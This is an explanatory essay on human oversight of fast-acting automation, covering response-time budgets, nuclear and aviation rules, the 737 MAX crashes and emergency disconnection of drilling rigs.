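# Human oversight of autonomous systems that act faster than people can respond, on offshore rigs and in orbit

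## What oversight means when a machine acts first

A floating drilling rig stays above its well by dynamic positioning, in which computer-controlled thrusters hold it in place without anchors. If the thrusters fail or push the wrong way, the rig moves off while a long pipe still joins it to the seabed. Before something breaks, the crew may have only seconds to start an emergency disconnection, which seals the well and releases the rig.

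Human oversight of autonomous systems means watching machines like this one and stepping in when they go wrong. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a deliberate and often assigned activity, in which people intervene when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law call for it. The paper is about AI, but its description also fits older machines. "Autonomous" here means only that a system acts without waiting for a person. Much of the automation on rigs, satellites and rockets follows fixed rules that engineers wrote out in full. Other systems, such as the AI agents that write software and manage files, use machine learning. Their behavior comes from training on data, so nobody can simply look it up beforehand in a set of written rules.

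Some machines act before anyone could intervene, and others act so often that nobody could keep up, so a description of oversight that assumes somebody has time to intervene doesn't fit them. People still write the rules for these machines and answer for the results, so they keep some kind of authority. It is hard to say what kind, and whether it counts as control.

### In the loop and on the loop

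Engineers and lawyers usually describe a person's role by where the person stands relative to a "loop", the repeating cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. A person is in the loop if the system cannot act until that person approves. A person is on the loop if the system acts by default while the person watches and can stop or change what it does.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the spatial image of a person "in" or "on" the loop obscures what matters, which is what the person contributes to the outcome. They liken a person in the loop to a gate, because no decision can be made without that person's contribution. A person on the loop is more like a switch, able to divert a process that otherwise finishes without them. Their example is a car that waits for its driver to confirm every lane change but picks its own route around traffic unless the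 driver objects. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing, so a regulator learns very little from a label for the whole car until someone specifies which decision it refers to.

A person who watches and decides not to intervene is still a gate if the system needs their sign-off, however routine the signature. If it needs none, their watching makes no difference to that particular output. Baum and Laux nonetheless give it weight, because the watcher would have corrected a faulty output. This value depends entirely on the watcher's ability to make that correction, so someone who could never have acted in time adds none of it, even with a screen and a stop button.

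A person can be in the loop without being an overseer. A clerk who clicks "approve" on every case without judging any of them is necessary to the process but does not oversee it. Baum and Laux reserve the term "overseer" for a person who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. They add that "substantially" has no settled measure.

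An older tradition grades automation by degree. The ten-level scale in common use goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which reviewed how people control remote undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms at different degrees of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic. On a rig, for example, the equipment can measure the drift, raise the alarm and work the valves by itself, while a person decides whether to press the disconnect button.

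Baum and Laux accept the scale as useful but point out that it doesn't mark the break between levels 5 and 6. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. A late answer therefore means that nothing happens under the approval rule, but that the machine acts under the veto rule. This difference matters a great deal for fast hazards, because when a rig is already adrift, doing nothing is the worse default.

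### Before, during and after the decision

People can exercise authority over a machine's decision by setting rules beforehand, approving or vetoing the decision while it is pending, or reviewing it later and changing the rules for the next one. Baum and Laux call the corrective versions of these anticipatory, synchronous and asynchronous, and class all three as "on the loop". The phrase more commonly refers only to a person who watches live.

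Which of the three a case belongs to depends on whether the person can intervene before the output takes effect, not on how much time passes. If decisions wait overnight for a reviewer who can still reject any of them, the reviewer acts during the decision, though slowly. A supervisor who reads a log one second after the brakes have engaged acts after it.

People can affect an individual decision directly only while it is being made, for example by vetoing a maneuver. Writing rules beforehand or reading logs afterward influences the process but not the single decision. Some control remains even when a machine acts too fast for anyone to intervene. A car's emergency brakes act too quickly for a driver to correct them, as Baum and Laux observe, but a person may still be able to adjust how sensitive they are or at what distance they trigger, perhaps within a range set by law. This is called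 advance authorization, in which people approve rules and limits beforehand and the machine then acts alone under them.

Every design choice constrains what a machine will do later, so oversight would lose its meaning if it included them all. Baum and Laux therefore count rule-setting as human correction only if it meets three requirements. It must concern a system already in service, it must fit a particular setting of use, and people must be able to examine how the system behaved and revise the rule. The last requirement links authority before the decision to authority after it, because people have no occasion to correct anything unless they compare the rule with what happened.

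Reviewing a system's actions afterward also has weaknesses. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months as they read anonymized conversations between 159 students and a learning assistant built on a language model, with each tutor required to comment on at least five conversations a week. The comments could shape later answers but could not change what a student had already read, and the tutors remained unsure whether their work made any difference, even after a redesign of the interface. Eight tutors on a statistics course are weak evidence about safety-critical work, but their doubts point to a practical problem, since reviewers have authority only if someone uses their findings to change the system. Faas and colleagues still expect this form of oversight to spread, because people reviewing afterward can cover more than people watching live.

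### Too fast, too many, or out of contact

The middle option closes for different reasons, and they call for different remedies.

Some events happen too fast for a person to respond. A driver whose car is about to hit a pedestrian has no time to weigh what the brakes are doing, and adding more supervisors would not help. Engineers can try to lengthen the time budget, the span between the first detectable sign of a hazard and the last moment at which a response can still work, for instance by detecting the hazard earlier. Where they cannot lengthen it enough, people have to make the decision in advance by setting rules.

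Sometimes people have enough time to consider each decision, but there are too many decisions to review. This happens with collision-avoidance maneuvers in large satellite constellations and with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out long chains of steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who must follow plans, tool calls and intermediate results that arrive faster than anyone can review them. These users click through repeated permission requests until they stop paying attention, a condition known as approval fatigue. Extra staff do help in these cases, as does asking fewer questions and reserving them for actions that could do lasting damage. Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding deliberate friction to the software, training people to notice their own fatigue, and rotating reviewers.

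Sometimes the machine is out of contact. A command to a spacecraft near Mars takes minutes to arrive, and an undersea vehicle without a cable may receive nothing from its operators at all. This can prevent people from making a decision even when it is neither urgent nor frequent. Relays and better links can help, as can a safe state, a condition the system can enter and hold without causing harm while people work out what to do. A rover on firm ground can stop and wait for instructions, but a rig drifting off its well cannot. A remedy that suits lost contact may therefore be useless when the problem is speed.

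Public debate tends to use the phrase "machine speed" for three different problems: too little time, too many decisions and too little skill. An opinion piece in the national security outlet The Cipher Brief argues that human review in fast operations often becomes rubber-stamping, which slows the system down without protecting anyone. Its examples differ more than that argument suggests. The first is a problem of speed, because attackers now exploit newly disclosed software flaws within hours or days, and a repair that waits for approval can come too late. The second is Lavender, an AI system that reportedly produced target lists for the Israeli military in Gaza. According to the reporting it cites, by +972 Magazine and Local Call, operators under extreme pressure to strike at a high pace approved targets they could not meaningfully check. The problem there was the volume of targets, at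 a pace that people had set and could have lowered. Another example concerns American "digital escorts" who entered code changes for Microsoft engineers in China and often did not understand them. More time would have helped these escorts little, because they lacked the necessary skill.

Someone who mistakes volume for speed will give up on human approval when a slower pace or more staff would have preserved it, while someone who makes the opposite mistake will hire supervisors to watch events that end before they can react. The piece in The Cipher Brief does suggest either slowing or narrowing the system so that the reviewer has a real role, or acknowledging that the machine decides and building controls around that. A crew whose rig is already moving has only the second option.

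### Tracking and tracing

If control is possible without a live veto, it needs a definition that does not depend on one. The best-known candidate comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. According to Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapon systems, and within a year it was a central theme of United Nations talks. Diplomats liked the phrase but had trouble explaining it, and Liu and Xu find that it still has no generally accepted definition.

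Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people control an action when the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let that mechanism include machines and arrived at two necessary conditions.

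Tracking requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is what the system would have done if the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a machine-learning image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error until someone noticed that it was responding to snow in the background. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Fixed rules can fail in the same way. Suppose a rule disconnects a rig whenever its satellite-navigation reading moves too far. If the signal jumps while the vessel sits still, the rig disconnects from the well for no reason, because the rule depends on the reading rather than the vessel's actual position. A person in the loop might notice the mismatch. A machine that acts alone has to respond correctly without that help, so its makers must vary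 the circumstances in tests beforehand and check whether its response changes with them.

The condition requires only reasonable reliability, to a standard that depends on the purpose, and the relevant reasons can belong to designers or lawmakers instead of the operator. Designers can also meet it by simplifying the surroundings. For example, a vehicle that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control on a road that keeps cyclists out. This is encouraging for machines that do one narrow job in a well-understood place.

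Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. A drunk driver who could not control the car at the moment of a crash is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. When a machine acts alone, no one can control it at the moment of action, so responsibility always depends on who understood what beforehand.

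Human control requires that the same person understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. The system is then out of control, although no one meant any harm. They also discuss collision avoidance in aircraft, where the standing policy is to defer to the system in a split-second emergency. A pilot who could have checked beforehand whether the equipment would allow a safe response, but did not, may be to blame for a collision even though no one in the cockpit could have prevented it by then. If the pilot had no fair chance to check, the blame passes to those who built, inspected or maintained the equipment.

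### Is advance authorization real control?

The literature is divided on this point, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the two sides as they appear in the debate over autonomous weapons. Roorda holds that an autonomous weapon can remain under sufficient control with nobody involved at the moment of attack, provided that commanders followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, when they decided to deploy it. On this view, if commanders send the weapon where it does not belong, they are clearly at fault. Peter Asaro and others answer that a human operator must make a decision close to the time of each attack, and that nothing done earlier can replace that decision.

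People who write about AI in general have adopted the stricter view. Liu and Xu want people to be able to understand and intervene at the critical stages of a system's operation. For high-risk uses such as surgical robots, they would limit AI to a supporting role and leave the final decision to a person. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, treats the ability to intervene as a separate design requirement, which neither an emergency shutdown nor a change of settings satisfies. By that standard, a well-chosen limit on a machine is not enough if nobody can interrupt it.

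Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control in the moral sense does not require a person to be near the event in space or time. But they argue, against him, that a procedure on paper does not give a commander the understanding that tracing demands. They cite the former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who lists what a general would have to weigh before deploying an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, its resistance to tampering and whether staff could switch it off at once. They doubt that commanders can do all this merely because a rule obliges them to.

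The disagreement depends largely on how well people can foresee the situations a machine will face. The strongest argument for having a person decide in the moment is that rules do not cover every situation, and somebody must notice when one falls outside them. Such situations arise constantly on a battlefield, and they arise for AI agents too. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list all the action sequences of a system designed to be flexible, so testing before release cannot replace supervision while it runs. The problem is much smaller when a rig leaves its position, because there are only a few quantities to measure and one drastic action to take or withhold. Some objections to autonomous weapons also rest on the belief that a machine should never decide over a human life, however well it performs, and that belief has little bearing on a rule for closing a valve. The case for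 advance authorization therefore looks considerably stronger for fixed-rule safety equipment than for the systems that started the debate.

Setting limits in advance can still fall short of meaningful oversight. Baum and Laux's full definition of an overseer includes monitoring and the ability to intervene, and they leave open whether a person who only sets limits in advance meets it. They do insist that people be able to revise the limit later. A disconnection limit meets that requirement if the crew works it out for each well and corrects it after each false alarm. If the same limit were fixed at the factory and no one could change it, it would be part of the machine's design rather than a form of human oversight.

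## The time a person needs and the time a hazard allows

Whether anyone can intervene in time is partly a matter of arithmetic. Designers can rely on a person to stop a hazard only if

detection + diagnosis + decision + action + communication delay ≤ time to harm − equipment time

The time a person needs to respond starts at the first detectable sign of trouble. Detection lasts until the person notices that sign, so it includes any delay in the sensors and the alarm. Diagnosis is working out what has gone wrong, and decision is choosing what to do about it. Action is the physical response, such as reaching a switch and pressing it. Communication delay is the time data takes to reach the person plus the time an order takes to reach the machine. It is close to zero in a cockpit but can be longer than everything else for a satellite out of range of its ground stations.

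Time to harm is the time until the damage occurs. Equipment time is how long the machinery takes to act once it receives a command, such as the time a brake needs to slow a car or a valve needs to close. The time budget is time to harm minus equipment time.

Suppose a leak causes damage 60 seconds after the first sign, and the valve that stops it takes 25 seconds to close. The operator then has 35 seconds to respond, or 30 if the alarm sounds five seconds late. Making the valve close ten seconds faster saves as much time as getting the operator to think ten seconds faster, and is usually easier.

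The terms on the left do not always follow one another in order. A pilot may pull on the controls before knowing what is wrong, and a practiced response to one unmistakable alarm needs hardly any diagnosis. It still helps to list the terms separately, because a quoted "response time" often covers only some of them.

### Why an average misleads

Response times vary from person to person, and from day to day in the same person. They cannot fall below zero but can be almost indefinitely long, so their distribution usually has a long tail of slow responses, and these are the ones that lead to accidents.

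In a made-up example, response times follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow the ordinary bell curve, with a median of 12 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5. The share of people who respond within t seconds is then Φ(ln(t/12)/0.5), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. About 36% respond within 10 seconds, 85% within 20 and 97% within 30. The mean is 13.6 seconds. If an engineer rounded that mean up to 14 and designed for it, nearly four people in ten would respond too late. The design would have to allow 38 seconds to cover 99% of people and 56 seconds to cover 99.9%.

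The spread of response times matters as much as the median. If training cut the log standard deviation to 0.25 without changing the median, the share of people responding within 20 seconds would rise to 98%, but the share responding within 10 seconds would fall to 23% because fewer people would be unusually quick. Greater consistency helps only when the time allowed is longer than the median response time.

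Whether a person can respond in time is therefore a matter of probability. A designer needs to know what fraction of people will finish responding in time under bad conditions, and whether the hazard is mild enough to tolerate the others finishing too late.

### Measured response times

In a laboratory, a person takes roughly a quarter of a second to press a single button when an expected light comes on. Responding to a real emergency takes longer because the person must also diagnose the problem and decide what to do. Even a slightly more realistic task slows the response. In one driving experiment, people took an average of 0.87 seconds to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign.

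The most extensive measurements of human response time come from cars that drive themselves part of the time and then return control to the driver. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. They measured the time from an alert, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 mean takeover times from these experiments averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

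That range depends a good deal on how much time the drivers had. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Under otherwise equal conditions, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer to respond with a long time budget than with a short one. People with time to spare check the mirrors and settle into the seat, so a slow response does not prove that a driver could not have responded faster. Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds. Somewhat surprisingly, age had no consistent effect.

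Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results, including the 2.72-second mean, to set safe time budgets, because outliers cause the collisions and the researchers had only means to work with. They found that the mean and the standard deviation rise together, with a correlation of 0.82, so conditions that slow the typical driver probably lengthen the slowest responses too. The means also leave out drivers who never responded, so the published figures are too low. A quick response can also be a bad one, and several of the experiments found harsh braking or steering when the time budget was short.

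The measurement also stops when the driver first touches the controls, although a driver may brake well before understanding the traffic. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which operators of automated vehicles often needed about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before taking over. That is ten times the simulator average, which measures the time to start acting. The 27 seconds is closer to the time a person needs to return their full attention to the road. The shorter figure applies when a hazard requires only braking. A driver who must judge a gap in traffic needs something nearer the longer one, as does a driller who takes over a half-finished sequence from an automated system.

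*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, a later review of 51 studies, supports some of these findings. It associates alerts with a 64.7% cut in takeover time, a much larger effect than the roughly 0.6 seconds Zhang and colleagues found. Their review also found that heavier traffic lengthened takeovers, whereas the later one found that it shortened them. Busy roads may keep some drivers alert while giving others more to check. A correction factor from either review needs testing on the system at hand before anyone uses it in a safety calculation.

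Control rooms are harder to study, because a full crew and a full-scale simulator are expensive and each run gives only one response time. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body, ran simulator experiments with nuclear crews in the late 1980s. The resulting method uses a median response time and a log standard deviation to estimate the chance that a crew responds too late, as in the example above. Nuclear analysts can therefore account for unusually slow responses, provided that the simulated emergencies resemble real ones.

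### The ten-minute and thirty-minute rules

Most designers have no distribution of response times for their own operators, so they use a round number. In refineries and chemical plants, risk analysts commonly count an operator's response to an alarm as a safeguard only if the operator has at least ten minutes, and even then they usually assume the response fails one time in ten. The ten-minute minimum is a rule of thumb, not a legal limit. Companies set their own figures, and a complicated response needs more time.

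Nuclear regulators are stricter. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites in Britain, says a plant should need no human intervention for about 30 minutes after a safety system starts. Faults that develop faster than that should trigger the protection automatically. ONR's guide to the rule for inspectors is *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024). The protection equipment mostly follows fixed rules, such as starting a pump when a pressure crosses a limit.

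The guide breaks an emergency into stages that closely match the inequality. The system detects the fault and alerts the operators, who then notice the alert, diagnose the fault, plan a response and carry it out. The plant's owner has to show that the operators finish before the last moment at which the safety system can start and still bring the plant to a safe condition. The owner may not count on any manual action in the first 30 minutes after the alert, so an action that takes five minutes to carry out can count only if that last moment comes at least 35 minutes after the alert. If diagnosis and planning would take longer than 30 minutes, that longer time replaces the 30 minutes.

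ONR states explicitly that the 30-minute rule is not based on a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The rule is meant to guard against hasty mistakes as much as slow responses, because people make the most mistakes right after something goes wrong, when they are under stress, facing many alarms and not yet sure what is happening. It requires designers to build enough protection to work without operators through that period. Operators may still start a safety system early or restore one that has failed, but they should not be able to switch off one that is responding correctly.

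ONR allows exceptions, which show that the 30 minutes mainly protects time for diagnosis and decision. A crane driver who hears an alarm may get credit for responding much sooner. The driver is already handling the load, there are few possible faults, and the response to all of them is to stop the crane. Diagnosis and decision therefore take almost no time, and the driver needs time mainly to detect the alarm and act. Owners of older plants can also argue for an earlier manual response if automation is not reasonably practicable, but they must support the claim with a task analysis and a margin for uncertainty. ONR reminds its inspectors that available time is never the only influence on performance, since an operator with plenty of time can still fail because of a poor display or an unclear procedure.

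Other bodies use the same number with small differences. The association of Western European regulators counts from the event, whereas ONR counts from when the operators learn of it. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions out in the plant, where somebody has to walk to the equipment.

*Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a General Electric conference paper, describes a 1984 US standard that set simple timing tests for choosing between operator action and automatic protection. The standard's current successor is the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed October 2024), which covers how to calculate, validate and track the time each manual action needs.

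ONR is rewriting the broader principles behind the British rule. It issued its guide to interpreting them in November 2024 and does not plan to revisit that guide until 2029. According to ONR's *Safety assessment principles consultation 2026* (2026), comments on the new principles closed on 18 September and the final version was due in December. In the draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), ONR still tells designers to minimize the need for people to intervene at short notice. ONR also says designers should account for the time and information people need to become aware of the situation when they take over from a failed automatic function.

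### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft designers cannot give pilots half an hour to respond. During certification of the 737 MAX, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a particular failure immediately and correctly. In two crashes that killed 346 people, the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

The failure involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), rule-based software with no machine learning. New engines had given the aircraft a tendency to pitch up when its nose was already high. MCAS countered this by moving the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It acted when a sensor indicated that the main wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

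*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the American accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the fullest account of what Boeing assumed. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognize an unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure or exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the force on the control column, and that they would follow the emergency steps they had memorized, which included using two switches to cut power to the stabilizer motor. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and Boeing used them for all its models.

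Boeing tested pilots in a simulator. The test moved the stabilizer as MCAS would but did not simulate the sensor fault that might cause the movement. In a real aircraft, a bad reading from that sensor also sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and brings up warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots in the simulator faced one clear symptom, without these warnings, and responded to it. Boeing rated the hazard "major", two grades below "catastrophic".

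On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, the stick shaker went off at takeoff, the instruments disagreed, and once the flaps were up MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots trimmed it back up. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes, and the pilots countered each push until the final few. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the captain began to respond about three seconds after the first nine-second push ended, but only partly undid it. The crew soon discussed the cutout switches and used them to cut power to the trim motor. By then the aircraft was badly out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. They appear from the flight data to have restored power to the motor shortly before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

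Both crews moved their hands quickly enough to pass a reaction-time test. They lost their time working out which of several alarms mattered and which procedure fitted. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault. They recognized after several pushes that the aircraft was trimming itself nose down, used the cutout switches and landed safely. The three crews responded differently to much the same failure, roughly as one would expect if response times vary, and none matched the single immediate response in the safety assessment.

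The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It asked the agency to make Boeing reconsider its assessments in light of every alert a failure could set off, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as Boeing had assumed. It asked the FAA to do the same for all other American-certified airliners and to inform foreign regulators. It also asked for validated methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and for rules requiring manufacturers to use them. The last two recommendations were to develop design standards for systems that show a crew which failure to deal with first, and to require manufacturers to install them. A joint study by the FAA and industry had noted in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB thought that better methods had probably appeared since, but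 that certification did not require them.

### Why watching makes people slower

Someone who only watches a machine is in a worse position than the 737 pilots, who were flying by hand. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask those same people to monitor the automation and take over whatever it cannot handle. The operators' skills fade for lack of use, and the cases left to them are the hard ones. Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that after about half an hour, even a motivated person can no longer effectively monitor a display on which little happens. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, since their operators get the least practice.

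The watcher loses what psychologists call "situation awareness", which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this loss in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program built from explicit rules, which then failed. People who had left the decisions to the program were slower to decide for themselves afterward than people who had been making them all along. They had seen the relevant facts but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mostly to the change from actively working on a problem to passively receiving its solution. The effect was smaller when people kept a larger part in the decision.

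Passive watching adds to the time a person needs. Detection takes longer because the watcher's attention has wandered, and diagnosis takes longer because the watcher has to rebuild a picture of the situation that an active operator already has. More reliable automation lengthens both. Saghafian and colleagues call this the automation conundrum, a term from Endsley.

Dynamic positioning can run for long stretches without trouble. Hogenboom, Rokseth and colleagues, in *Human Reliability and the Impact of Control Function Allocation*, cite a description of the operator's work as 99% boredom and 1% panic. They add that a supervisor who waits longer before intervening has more information but may act too late. The computer can also reject a position sensor it calculates is unreliable, and the operator may have to click through several screens to find out. The display causes that delay, though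 accident investigators might well attribute it to the operator.

Some people notice the problem but do not act because they trust the machine over their own judgment, a tendency called automation bias. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column carried by The Straits Times, describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of participants let a partly automated car drive into an object on the road. In a simulated fire, students followed a robot away from the exits. The column also reports that two academics at the Wharton business school coined the term "cognitive surrender" in February 2026 for adopting an AI system's judgment as one's own.

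Designers can speed up a human check by showing the machine's answer first, which saves diagnosis time, but automation bias can then ruin the check. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains why with a formula for software that AI models write and review. The probability that a flaw gets past both the maker and the checker is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance between them, which is positive when both tend to fail on the same cases. In an invented example, a machine errs in 10% of cases and a reviewer misses 10% of errors. If the two fail independently, 1% of cases end in an undetected error. If the reviewer reads the machine's answer first and therefore misses half of its errors, the figure is 5%. Ghanem notes that a person who has already read the verdict no longer counts as an independent check.

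### What training and displays can do

Practice helped drivers in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled, who took over about a second faster the second time than the first. That is a large gain on an average of 2.72 seconds. But most of the experiments tested each driver several times, so the average may understate the time needed in a real emergency, which is often the driver's first. Airlines prepare pilots by teaching them how each automatic mode can fail and having them fly by hand now and then, which is more or less what follows from Bainbridge's argument.

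Experience seems to help particularly with diagnosis. Saghafian and colleagues describe a study of remote ship monitoring in which experienced operators handled emergencies better, even with several alarms sounding, and were better at holding off when no intervention was needed. Their review covers only 12 articles, found in a 2022 search, so it is more useful for examples than for estimating the size of the benefit.

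Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual alert, although Zhang and colleagues had five or fewer studies for each comparison. In the newer review of 51 studies, head-up displays, which project information onto the windshield, were associated with 14.8% shorter takeover times. However, Saghafian and colleagues point to research suggesting that collision-avoidance systems can make drivers complacent if they are too cautious or give false alarms.

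Display design can also shorten diagnosis, where the 737 crews lost time. Hogenboom and colleagues recommend ecological displays, which show the limits of a process and how its parts connect, so that an operator can see what a reading means for the whole process. In an experiment they cite, Catherine Burns compared three such displays of a large process plant, and operators did better when the layout guided their eyes across related information. The NTSB's request for systems that show pilots which failure to deal with first is based on the same idea.

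These measures don't eliminate the slowest responses. A better alarm may save an awake driver a second or two but may not help one who has fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise engineers to focus less on new kinds of alert and more on giving drivers enough time, through longer-range sensors or radio warnings between cars. Nuclear plant designers give operators time to think by installing enough cooling water and automatic protection that the plant doesn't need their immediate action. Both approaches increase the time available, which engineers can control more easily than how quickly people respond.

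## Disconnecting a drifting rig from its well

When a floating rig loses its position, the depth of the water and the strength of the wind and current largely determine how long the crew has to disconnect it from the well. Engineers can gain a few seconds by making the equipment release the well faster, and crews can gain more by agreeing beforehand when to give the order. The automation on these rigs follows fixed rules and does not use machine learning.

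### The rig and its connection to the well

A dynamic positioning system has a power supply, thrusters and a control system, according to *Safe Termination of DP Operations using Battery Hybrid DP Systems* (Town, Karlsen and Hogenboom, 2019), a study for Norway's offshore safety regulator. The control system measures where the vessel is and directs the thrusters to counteract wind, waves and current. Rigs carry spare equipment in case something breaks. A class 2 vessel must hold its position after any one generator, thruster or other active component fails, and a class 3 vessel must also do so after a fire or flood in one compartment. Software on the bridge raises an alarm when the weather is so bad that the vessel could not hold its position after one more failure.

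The riser is a wide steel pipe that runs from the rig to the seabed. The drill pipe turns inside it, and drilling fluid returns through it to the surface. Its lower end connects to the blowout preventer, a tall stack of hydraulic valves bolted to the wellhead. Some of these valves, called rams, push steel blocks together from both sides of the hole. A blind shear ram cuts the drill pipe and seals the well, while a casing shear ram cuts heavier pipe but doesn't seal. The top part of the stack, the lower marine riser package, can unlatch and detach with the riser while the rest stays on the well and keeps it closed.

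A rig can lose its position in several ways. In a drift-off, the thrusters have too little power, or none, and the weather carries the vessel away. In a drive-off, a fault makes the thrusters push too hard and drive the vessel off the well. Town and colleagues add the force-off, in which everything works but the weather is too strong. Taking manual control can help in a drive-off, because the thrusters still run, but it achieves little in a blackout. A drive-off usually leaves less time to respond than a drift-off.

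### The disconnect sequence, step by step

In an emergency disconnect sequence, a computer sends a programmed series of commands to the equipment on the seabed. The Deepwater Horizon, which burned and sank in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, had one sequence for ordinary drill pipe and a longer one for heavy casing. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which regulates American offshore drilling, gives the timing of both in *EDS, AMF and Auto Shear Description for TSF Horizon*.

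| Command sent to the seabed | Ordinary sequence | Casing sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Cut heavy pipe with the casing shear ram | not used | 1 s |
| Close the valves on the high-pressure side lines | 1 s | 2 s |
| Cut the pipe and seal the well with the blind shear ram | 1 s | 25 s |
| Unlatch the side lines | 5 s | 5 s |
| Release hydraulic pressure from the other valves | 18 s | 43 s |
| Unlatch the lower marine riser package | 25 s | 54 s |
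| Sequence complete | 46 s | 75 s |

The well must be shut before the riser comes away. Most of the time is spent waiting for heavy steel parts to move. The crew also has to pick the right sequence for whatever is in the hole, and sometimes none will work. For example, the thick joints between lengths of drill pipe can be too strong for the blades to cut.

The main American industry standard, API Standard 53, requires the emergency disconnect sequence to finish within 90 seconds. It leaves the steps and their timing to each rig, as Fleece (2015) notes in *Case Study of Emergency Disconnect Sequence in the Gulf of Mexico*, and manufacturers have no typical sequence. Some rigs have a sequence that only unlatches the riser and cuts nothing. Fleece warns that this may disable the automatic systems meant to seal the well afterward. *Emergency Disconnect Sequence design recommendations* (2024),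 from the oil producers' association IOGP, describes gaps in the design of these sequences and recommends ways to close them.

### Watch circles

Crews decide when to disconnect by means of watch circles, which are limits on how far the rig may move from a point above the well. A BSEE presentation gives the formulas. Engineers first simulate a loss of power in the expected wind and current. They then find the point of disconnect, the distance at which the rig first exceeds any allowable limit, such as the bending of the riser or the load on the wellhead. If the rig reaches that point t seconds after losing power, then

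red time = t − sequence time

yellow time = t − sequence time − 90 seconds

The simulation converts these times into distances, which become the radii of the two circles. When the rig reaches the yellow circle, the crew stops work and prepares to disconnect. If it reaches the red circle, somebody must start the disconnect sequence.

The red time is the time budget from the previous section. The formula includes no time for a human response after the rig crosses the red line, so the operator has to notice the problem, diagnose it and confer with others before then. The 90 seconds between yellow and red are meant for this.

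Whether those 90 seconds are available depends on the location. The Marine Technology Society's *DP Operations Guidance* (2012) gives sample limits for one well. A rig without power would reach the point of disconnect after 142 seconds in a bad winter storm, and after 352 seconds in a strong ocean current with less wind. The sample leaves the sequence time blank, but the Deepwater Horizon's two times show how important it is.

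| Conditions | Time to point of disconnect | Sequence time | Red | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean current | 352 s | 46 s | 306 s | 216 s |
| Ocean current | 352 s | 75 s | 277 s | 187 s |
| Winter storm | 142 s | 46 s | 96 s | 6 s |
| Winter storm | 142 s | 75 s | 67 s | before the drift begins |

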